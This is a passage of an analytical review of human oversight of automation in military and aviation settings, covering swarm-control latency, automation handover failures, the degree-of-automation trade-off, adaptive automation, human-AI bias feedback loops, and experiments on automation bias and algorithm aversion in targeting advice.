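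Walker and colleagues report their experiment more fully in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). In it, 21 people steered 40 simulated robots to find 40 targets in a square 100 metres wide. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Each robot misread a new heading by a random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its heading with those of its neighbours. Every new heading brought back the errors that averaging had removed.

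Each person worked under three conditions: no delay, a 10-second delay in each direction, and the same delay with a display that predicted the robots' positions.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands issued | Connectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots' links hold the group together. With delay, people issued fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected, but people found fewer targets. With the prediction display, they found almost as many targets as without delay while issuing about a third fewer commands. This fits neglect benevolence, but the experiment varied the delay and the display, not the waiting time, so it cannot show how much of the result came from waiting.

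Participants also chose when to command the robots to keep a set distance from one another. Frequent users of this command covered more ground but had larger heading errors, while those who used it rarely let the swarm agree on a direction more often. Both groups found similar numbers of targets, so no single timing was best for every purpose. In the two delayed conditions, participants gave only 27 to 30% of their spacing commands after waiting more than 20 seconds, which was long enough to see a heading take effect.

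*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment that tested timing by having people change a swarm's shape and comparing when they gave each command with the calculated optimum. People learned to approximate the best timing, and displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement could help them. The researchers could calculate the optimum because they knew the swarm's rules and goal, which a military operator may not know. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests estimating a swarm's readiness from the time since the last command, the accuracy of its heading and how well it is holding together.

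Recent work also gives people fewer, larger commands to issue. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), users directed a helper robot that herded a swarm they could not control directly. Choosing ready-made movements for the helper improved performance and reduced workload compared with steering it by hand. The study used simulated robots. Its future work includes letting users switch between the two methods during a task, which would add flexibility but also handovers.

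### Handovers and mismatched decision cycles

A person who takes over from automation may make control inputs that suit earlier conditions rather than current ones. The National Research Council links pilot-involved oscillations to sudden manual takeovers, especially when the autopilot has been masking a change in how the aircraft flies. It gives the October 1994 crash of an ATR 72 airliner at Roselawn, Indiana, as a likely example. Ice was probably making the aircraft harder to control in roll while the autopilot compensated. The pilots had not felt the handling get worse, and after the autopilot disconnected they never regained stable flight.

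Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode while it is in another. At Nagoya in April 1994, the pilot of a China Airlines A300 accidentally selected the mode that makes the aircraft climb to abandon a landing. The crew noticed the setting several seconds later but engaged the autopilots, perhaps expecting them to resume the descent. The autopilots trimmed the nose up for a climb while the pilot pushed it down to land. When the pilot disconnected the autopilots and added power, the nose rose to 52.6 degrees and the aircraft stalled at 1,800 feet. The problem was not a lack of human involvement, since the pilot had been acting throughout.

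Rebuilding awareness takes time even when everyone knows which mode the system is in. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, whereas the Gripen's pilot had about 2.5 seconds. If a supervisor needs 10 seconds to understand an alert about an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, the aircraft will have moved 2.5 kilometres, and the supervisor will act on its old position unless the display keeps up and they look again before acting. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in crisis management, treats control as dependent on what operators can see, contest and override, but leaves open whether they can recognise when the system's picture of the situation has become inadequate. This also matters for neglect benevolence, because an operator has to tell a swarm that is settling from one that is failing.

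People and machines also make decisions at different speeds. LaMonica and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to diagram this for military aviation command and control. Each partner has its own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and arrows show where one partner observes the other's output. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses these paired diagrams to look for failures. In its invented example, software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the order changes with every small change in the data, or takes too long to understand, the controller may learn to ignore it or to accept it without understanding it.

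If the software updates its recommendation every 2 seconds and the controller needs 10 seconds to assess one, the software will have made five updates by the time the controller decides. Larwood and colleagues mention hysteresis, in which the system switches only after a clear change, as a cure for unstable output. For example, a warning light might come on above 55% and go off below 45%, so that it doesn't flicker when readings hover around 50%. But the same rule also delays the response to a real change.

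Two cycles can also correct the same error. If a person and a machine each respond with a *k* of 0.6 and a delay of one moment, the error would die out if either acted alone, but together they apply a *k* of 1.2 and the swings grow. Something related happened in the second Gripen crash, where the pilot and the automatic stabiliser shared control surfaces and their combined commands exceeded what the surfaces could do.

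### From steering to approving targets

The equation does not describe a single decision to approve a target. A pilot can move the stick slightly or reverse the movement, but an operator cannot order a quarter of a strike or cancel one with an opposite input. The National Research Council notes that even in flying, most tasks consist of separate, practised commands, and that oscillation arises only when a pilot controls the aircraft tightly and continuously.

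The equation applies better to settings that people revise repeatedly, such as the confidence that software must reach before it recommends a target. If a headquarters raises this threshold after some false identifications, the next reports may still cover strikes made under the old setting. Staff who then raise it again could miss real targets, and later lower it too far. Making smaller changes, or waiting for results from the new setting, should reduce these swings. This is an inference from the equation, and neither the aviation cases nor the swarm experiments tested it on targeting staff.

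Human reviewers have a rate limit too. Someone who needs 30 seconds for each recommendation can review 120 an hour. If 110 arrive each hour at even intervals, no queue forms. If 150 arrive each hour and all need a review, the queue grows by 30 an hour, and after two hours a new recommendation waits half an hour. The reviewer then approves it using information about the target's location that is half an hour old. As in the F-14 test, a trial that increased the load in steps but stopped at 110 an hour would have given no warning.

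The case for waiting applies only partly to military human-machine teams. A pause may help while software is still combining sensor reports, because its classification may settle, but an incoming missile keeps approaching in the meantime. Letting go worked for the T-38 pilot because the aircraft steadied itself once the pilot stopped correcting it. Targeting software that has misidentified a building has no similar tendency to correct itself if a supervisor steps back.

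## Laboratory experiments that vary how much is automated and when

In a laboratory, researchers can give one group more automation than another and keep everything else the same. Most of their experiments last minutes or hours and measure how well people perform under each arrangement. Very few let the result of one round change the conditions of the next, so these experiments test single links in a feedback loop much better than they test whole loops.

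### Taking over after the automation fails

People who have been watching a machine do a task often perform poorly when it fails and they have to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The person may have full authority and enough time to act but has lost track of what is going on, so the term means something different from "human out of the loop".

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris published an experiment in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, made varying shares of the decisions in a navigation task. The participants were students with no other task to distract them. After the expert system failed, slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of the current state of the task and what was likely to happen next. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley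 and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who only review a machine's answers think less about the problem.

The fading of skills that Bainbridge described cannot explain much of the students' slow recovery, because skills fade over months or years and the students had only just learned the task. Even an operator with excellent manual skills could therefore take over badly after one quiet shift.

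Later work showed that the effect depends on which function the machine takes over. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task. While the machine worked, their performance improved most when it carried out the actions, but they recovered worse if it then failed. Their awareness of the situation was higher when the machine made the choices.

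*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) examined how much of weapon release to automate. In the partly automated condition, a computer found and identified the target, and the person flying decided whether to fire. Participants tracked less accurately with no automation than with partial or full automation, but they responded faster to a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper treats this faster response as a reason, based on performance alone, to leave weapon release to the pilot. This evidence is limited because quick responses to a monitoring task do not show that the pilot would notice if the computer had identified the wrong target.

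None of these experiments could reveal a loop. The researchers decided in advance how much to automate, and participants' performance did not change that.

### The degree-of-automation trade-off

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Its main result was that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

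The meta-analysis measured each relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Suppose an experiment tests low, medium and high automation, which gives three pairs of levels to compare. If performance improves from low to medium and from low to high but drops from medium to high, it rises in two pairs and falls in one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A tau of 1 means every increase in automation improved the result, and −1 means every increase made it worse.

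| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |

The clearest result is that more automation improves routine performance. The effect on workload is weak and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Six experiments found lower workload with more automation, two found higher workload and four found no difference. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

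The losses were largest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual work. The suggested explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation. For an air-defence crew, software that recommends which radar track to engage would therefore be riskier than software that only labels the tracks.

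The −0.90 should be read with caution. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured the return to manual work. Tau also measures only how consistently performance fell, so even a small drop can produce a value near −1. The meta-analysis counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a real effect in a small experiment could be recorded as no effect.

The results also cast doubt on the popular advice to choose a medium degree of automation, because they show no threshold at which automation's drawbacks begin. A medium degree may still have other advantages. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), people worked with a robot at four levels of support. Errors fell with each increase in support, but participants felt most absorbed and most in control at the two middle levels. The experiment did not test whether people who feel more involved also recover better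 after a failure.

### Nuclear operators and realistic tasks

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such results may not apply to professionals doing complex work. They picked out the four experiments with other participants and added work from nuclear control-room simulators. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give the fuller list. The table shows what happened as automation increased, and a dash means there was no measurement.

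| Participants and task | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing simulated drones | Worse | – | No difference |
| Active-duty personnel supervising several drones | No difference | – | No difference |
| Air traffic controllers | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Airline pilots in a full simulator | Better | – | – |
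| Mostly engineers in a nuclear simulator | Better | No difference | No difference |
| Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator | No difference | – | Better |

These results do not look much like the lumberjack effect, but several of the "no difference" entries are weak evidence. The drone-routing experiment had six participants, and the experiment with several drones had three for each level of automation. Experiments this small would miss all but very large effects.

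The last row became the centre of the dispute. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports the experiment, in which eight crews of three operators worked in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. They used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, one of which was manual. Each crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure-relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The crew could fix this by closing a second valve in the same line. A separate disturbance followed, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events made the stuck valve matter again.

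More automation did not worsen the crews' performance or change their workload, and it improved their situation awareness. The paper therefore warns designers against applying predictions from simple tasks to complex ones.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not properly test the trade-off. Their main objection is that the valve failed but the procedure system did not. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and nobody expects it to harm performance. It is also unclear how to classify the result. Jamieson and Skraaning listed it under routine performance in 2018, while the later paper presents it as failure performance and says the experiment did not measure routine performance.

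Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues consider knowing the valve's actual position more important in a failure.

Eight crews is also a small sample. Suppose a researcher compares the same eight crews at two degrees of automation and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold. By a rough calculation, the average difference would have to be about 1.15 times as large as its typical variation from crew to crew. A smaller loss could matter a great deal in a nuclear plant and still go undetected.

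*The Harder They Fall* (2020) replies to this criticism and maintains the original conclusion. The researchers had also reanalysed their data with two further scenarios, which increased statistical power, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. This weakens the objection about sample size but does not answer the one about the procedure system, which still never failed. They respond to that objection by arguing that automation in real accidents often works as designed while something it depends on, such as a sensor, has failed. An experiment on that kind of failure is useful even if it does not test what the meta-analysis measured.

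With more automation, the operators rated themselves as having more of the difficulties that the out-of-the-loop problem predicts. Degree of automation accounted for about 20% of the variation in these ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning give the ratings little weight because performance did not change, whereas Wickens and colleagues think experienced operators' judgement deserves more. The ratings could matter for a feedback loop even if performance was unaffected, since operators who feel out of touch may start to check more or switch the system off. The experiment did not follow the crews for long enough to show whether they did.

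The experiment did have repeated rounds, with each crew meeting a stuck valve in four scenarios. Critics say the crews would hardly have been surprised after the first one. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions, which is a standard way to keep such learning from distorting a comparison. But a study of feedback loops would have measured the learning, for example by comparing crews that started with the most automated version to crews that started by hand, and checking whether the difference lasted into later scenarios.

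An exploratory 2009 study in the same laboratory tested more directly whether operators lose track of what a highly automated plant is doing. Automation took the simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators had to help when something failed. The researchers flagged 17 of 144 observations as possible cases of operators being out of the loop, but after examining them reported that the expected performance losses were absent. The study did not include a less automated condition for comparison, so it cannot show whether more manual work would have led to better recoveries.

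Research on driving is similarly inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found unsuitable levels of workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as manual driving.

Experiments on students doing fairly simple tasks therefore support the trade-off well, especially the routine benefit. It remains uncertain for trained crews. The control-room results do not refute it, but they show that a designer cannot predict the likely loss in a military unit from a laboratory average.

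### Steady reliability and a return to manual work

How consistently a machine performs can matter as much as how much it does. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. The participants were 24 people who worked on a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which participants were supposed to notice and correct themselves.

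The automated system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the others. Participants with constant reliability detected about 33% of the system's failures, compared with about 82% for those with variable reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

This is better evidence for the link between steady performance and reduced monitoring than the single experiment Lee and See cite. In terms of the trust equation, users have little reason to revise their trust in a machine that performs steadily, but keep having reason to do so when its reliability changes.

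Another group, which had only the engines to watch, detected failures very well whatever the pattern of reliability. The poor detection in the main experiment therefore came from combining steady automation with other work. It is hard to say how much of it was complacency in the strict sense, because participants had good reasons to give some of their attention to steering and fuel.

Making a machine less consistent would be a perverse way to improve monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried a different remedy in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants worked on a similar simulation for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave some of them manual control of the engine task for ten minutes and then automated it again. For a comparison group, the task stayed automated throughout.

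All groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. Those who then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed than they had before. A short return to manual control can therefore change behaviour after it ends. The sessions were too short to show whether the benefit lasts an hour or a month, which a military unit would need to know.

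The researchers gave the manual period either to everyone in the group at a fixed time or only to people whose monitoring had been poor. The second rule creates a short balancing loop, in which missed failures lead to manual work, which then reduces missed failures. The researchers designed this loop and ran it only once, so the experiment shows that such a loop can work, but not that one develops on its own.

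### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during the task. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a form that starts an automated action when it detects a change in the person, such as physiological signs of high workload. The designer sets the threshold and the response in advance, so the machine can act only within those limits.

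Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) varied whether and when software took over one of the participant's tasks in a simulated reconnaissance mission with several unmanned air and ground vehicles. Participants identified targets in images from the air vehicles, planned routes for the ground vehicles, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, they did all of this by hand. In another, software identified the targets throughout. In the adaptive condition, that software started only if the participant missed too many changes on the map.

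Both forms of automation improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload compared with manual work. The adaptive version improved change detection and reduced workload more than constant automation did. The experiment contained a feedback loop, because a participant's performance determined how much work the machine did next, which in turn affected performance. But the loop operated within one short mission, and the experiment did not test whether people who could count on help would gradually put less effort into the map.

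When performance was poor, the 1996 adaptive experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gave the operator more work, while their 2009 experiment gave the operator less. Both responses can be right, because a bored operator may need a task and an overloaded one may need relief. But a system that only counts missed events cannot distinguish boredom from overload. If it relieved a bored operator, they would have even less to do, and they might miss more events and lose more work to the machine. Giving an overloaded operator more work would also worsen performance. Either mistake would turn a loop that the designer intended as balancing into a reinforcing one. The researchers avoided this problem by creating conditions in which they knew which remedy was appropriate, whereas a military system would have to determine that during an operation.

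The timing of requests to the operator can also affect performance. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied how often software prompted people to consider a new plan for a team of simulated vehicles. More frequent prompts could raise workload so much that the whole team performed worse. Participants who replanned when they saw fit tended to do worse than those who followed the prompts closely.

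A prompt takes attention even if the operator rejects the plan. If each prompt takes 20 seconds to assess and a new one arrives every 30 seconds, the operator has only 10 seconds between prompts for everything else. More opportunities to intervene can therefore reduce the quality of each intervention. However, the experiment used a fixed prompting rate, so the rate could not change when an operator fell behind. A feedback loop might develop if poor performance caused the software to issue more new plans, but the experiment did not test this.

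The degree of automation can also affect how much risk people take. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), participants pumped up a virtual balloon for a growing reward, which they lost if the balloon burst. One of the experiments compared four levels of automation with 43 participants, a number inferred from its reported statistics. Higher levels reduced participants' sense of agency, or feeling of causing the outcome, and those with less of it pumped less. More automation therefore made them more cautious, but they risked only points, so the result is weak evidence about decisions to use force.

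Unlike most experiments on degree of automation, the balloon task has repeated rounds with visible results. Participants learned from the results, and the level of automation did not significantly affect this learning. The level did not change in response to their behavior. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people react to outcomes, but no sign that more automation makes them react less.

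### Bias over repeated rounds

*How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closest to testing a whole loop, in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, participants briefly saw a group of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Each answer was correct half the time, but participants chose "more sad" in about 53% of cases.

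The researchers trained an AI system on these answers. The system amplified the bias, choosing "more sad" in about 65% of cases. This can happen because a system trained on ambiguous examples can match more of the training answers by favouring the more common one. If 53% of the answers to completely ambiguous faces are "more sad", always choosing "more sad" matches 53% of them, while guessing evenly matches half.

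New participants then judged faces, saw the AI system's answer and could change their own. They showed almost no bias at first, but over repeated rounds the answers they gave before seeing the system's shifted towards "more sad", which they chose in about 56% of cases on average. People simply accepting the system's advice on the spot cannot explain this shift. The system had learned a bias from one group of people, amplified it and passed it to another group.

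A similar chain made up only of people produced much less amplification. Participants were also less influenced when they believed the AI system's answers came from another person. In further experiments on moving dots, a biased system made people more biased but an accurate one made them more accurate, so the same process can also spread good judgement.

This evidence is stronger than any from the experiments on degree of automation, because the researchers ran repeated rounds, included comparison conditions and measured an effect on later behaviour. However, they did not retrain the AI system on the answers of the people it had influenced and then give it to a further group, so it is unclear whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade as people noticed it. The sessions were also short, and participants were members of the public with little at stake.

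The experiment is most relevant to the data loop, in which an organisation stores people's decisions and trains software on them. An analyst who has worked for months with a system that marks too many threats might see more threats even in images the system has not marked. The analyst's judgement would then be less independent of the software than it appears, even if the analyst marked an image before looking at the software's answer. This inference comes from judgements of faces and needs testing with trained analysts and the images they use.

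### When the pair does worse than its better half

Adding a person to a machine does not guarantee a better decision. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

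An analyst working with a system can do better than the analyst alone but worse than the system alone. In a hypothetical set of 100 images, the analyst alone classifies 80 correctly and the system alone classifies 90 correctly. When they work together, the analyst corrects 4 of the system's 10 errors but also overrules 10 of its correct answers, so the pair gets 84 right.

Combining people with an AI system tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better at the task to begin with, but worse results than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. People who are better at the task may also be better at recognising which of the machine's answers to reject. The type of task also mattered, with losses on tasks that required a decision and better results on tasks that required people to create something.

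The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and current AI systems are far more capable than the ones they used, so the average loss may have changed. If the result still depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task, better systems would increase the number of tasks in which a person's changes make the result worse on average. But these experiments mostly counted all errors equally, so the average can obscure the cases that matter most. A reviewer who changes several correct answers to wrong ones but prevents one strike on a hospital may still be worth having.

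The experiments also measured performance under one fixed arrangement, so they could not show whether a person who wrongly overruled the system would later defer to it more, or whether an organisation that saw such mistakes would take away the power to overrule. This question matters in practice when the software is upgraded. Reviewers who learned to correct a weak system may keep overruling its successor at the same rate, and the team could lose part of the improvement until they find out how much better the new version is.

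## Experiments on how soldiers and civilians use targeting advice

Few participants in those experiments had to imagine that lives depended on their answers. In five other experiments, participants received advice on whether a target was hostile or whether to attack it, and the results appear to conflict. American civilians usually changed their answers when a robot contradicted them about a drone target. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers. US Army cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, and labels on a gunner's screen made no detectable difference to Australian cadets. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what participants could check and what the researchers measured.

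### Advice that participants could not check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could process such images but was fallible. It agreed with them in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the right answer.

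The first experiment used a life-sized robot, either physically present or projected on a screen. The second took place online with three virtual robots, some more human-like than others. These differences had little or no effect on how often people gave in to a robot's advice.

| | 135 students | 423 online participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
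| Reversed their decision on firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first identification | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a student who was right. The students' first answers were right about 72% of the time, so the robot was right in only about 28% of disagreements, and following it was bound to lower their accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53.8% only in the rounds where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, students kept their answer 98.8% of the time, so their accuracy over all rounds fell to roughly 63%.

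This was automation bias only if participants relied on the robot more than the evidence warranted. Students who reversed their answer had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People who are unsure and think their partner is more capable have some reason to switch.

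Students could judge the robot's quality only by how often it agreed with them. A student who is right 72% of the time and a good robot that is right 90% of the time should agree in about 8 of 12 rounds. The random robot agreed in 6, and few people would notice the difference. The experiment therefore shows that people relied heavily on an unproven adviser. It had no human adviser for comparison, so they might have followed a person just as readily.

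The confidence ratings matter more for a feedback loop. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, although the robot agreed at random and its agreement carried no information. The researchers never revealed the right answers, so the robot's agreement was the only feedback participants had. Targeting staff who seldom learn what was in a building they struck could be in a similar position. If their own first answers also drifted towards the machine's, as in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, agreement would become more common and the system would look better without improving. Holbrook and colleagues did not test this. They also stress that they designed their task to make the stakes feel grave and that it does not resemble real military target identification.

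### Knowledge of AI and the aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task whose answers they could partly check. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. The last five rounds were harder. After each identification, participants usually received advice and could change their answer.

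The advice varied in three ways, which gave eight conditions:

- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The researchers described the source as extensively tested and trained, or as still in testing and training.
- The advice was right or wrong.

In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as knowledge of it increases. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would overrate it, and those who know a lot would recognise its limits. They scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice is 20% at the lowest score, peaks at 25% and falls to 16% at the highest.

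The upper end of this curve has little data behind it. The average score was 0.23, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. With *x* for the score, the model adds

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

to the log-odds of switching, which is the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. This expression rises until *x* is about 0.42 and then falls. Starting from 20%, it reaches 16% only when *x* is 1, a score that nobody had. At about 0.9, roughly the highest score in the sample, it gives 19%. The best-informed participants may therefore have switched about as often as the least informed.

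Switching is also different from automation bias, because someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The share of changes that were improvements comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledge helps people choose when to switch, though people who know more about AI may differ in other ways too. The result compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that a soldier who learns more about AI will make better choices.

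### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. For comparison they took 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their paper reports the results on several bases:

| Measure | Rounds counted | Civilians | Cadets |
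|---|---|---:|---:|
| Switched answer, in the paper's tables | All rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Switched answer, in the paper's text | Not stated | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Automation bias | Easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Automation bias, adjusted for participants' characteristics | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion | Easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

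On either basis, cadets switched about two-fifths less often than civilians. Automation bias here means switching to the AI algorithm's wrong answer in an easier round, where participants could have found the right answer by looking. Cadets did this less than half as often as civilians. The rates in the fourth row are about twice those in the third because the fourth row excludes rounds in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible.

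The aversion figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice and conclude that it was much more common than bias in both groups. They describe counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant, but the count probably also includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The totals, 1,592 rounds for civilians and 516 for cadets, are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. About half of those rounds should have had correct advice, so the cadets' 229 cases of "aversion" would be almost 90% of their rounds with correct advice, which is implausible if the cadets could do the task.

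If participants' first answers were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, cadets would have accepted correct AI advice in about 29 of the roughly 59 rounds where it contradicted them, or about half. Civilians would have accepted it in about 78 of roughly 382, or about a fifth. These estimates could be well off because the main rounds had time limits and practice did not, but the reported tie in aversion is still not good evidence that the two groups were equally averse.

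Military training might explain the cadets' lower rate of bias, but so might several other differences. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. Civilians identified 52%, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. Civilians who got every practice round right later switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

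Kahn and colleagues argue that the surveys remain comparable because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. The gap also remains after they adjust for practice accuracy, sex, age and background in AI. But the adjusted comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of the survey year or of whatever else distinguishes people who enter West Point. Comparing cadets before and after a course on AI would test the effect of training more directly.

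Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases, according to the paper's text) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of calibrated trust. Relying more on better-tested equipment would be sensible in practice, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no significant difference to the cadets.

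### Human intelligence, software and explanations

The source of the advice did matter to Israeli military personnel. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky tested this in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) with a replica of a decision-support system that a military has used for targeting. The paper's abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 participants. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, calls the method an experimental survey in which people assess intelligence on a target from either AI or human analysts.

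Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an algorithm. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The researchers found no automation bias and describe the result as algorithm aversion.

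Aversion here means approving strikes less often when software proposes them than when a person does. It is not necessarily a mistake, because the software might deserve less trust. People who are averse to software can still approve too many of its proposals. Suppose that officers approve 80% of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 70% of those proposed by software, and that half of the proposals from each are justified. The officers are averse to the software, but they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes for every 100 it proposes.

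Some of the reluctance may be about moral judgement more than accuracy. The field study *Robots in the moral loop* gave people advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a human. Several doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and one called the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Such doubts could explain why collateral damage widened the gap among the Israeli participants, since deciding how much civilian harm is acceptable is a moral question. None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, but people who give in to advice may still describe the choice as their own.

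More detailed information about the target closed the gap between software and human intelligence. The abstract makes the slightly weaker claim that explanations reduced aversion, and adds that they led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This is evidence that changing the interface can change how much people rely on the software, even if its accuracy stays the same. Whether decisions improve depends on which recommendations people then accept. If explanations raise approval of justified and unjustified strikes equally, they close the gap but also cause more wrongful attacks. A stricter test would plant errors in some recommendations and measure whether explanations help people reject the faulty ones.

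### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian Army funded an experiment on a more immediate decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners in a shelter, protecting soldiers 500 metres away. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run. The stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had labels like those of vision AI, software that detects and names objects in a picture. The labels could be right or wrong.

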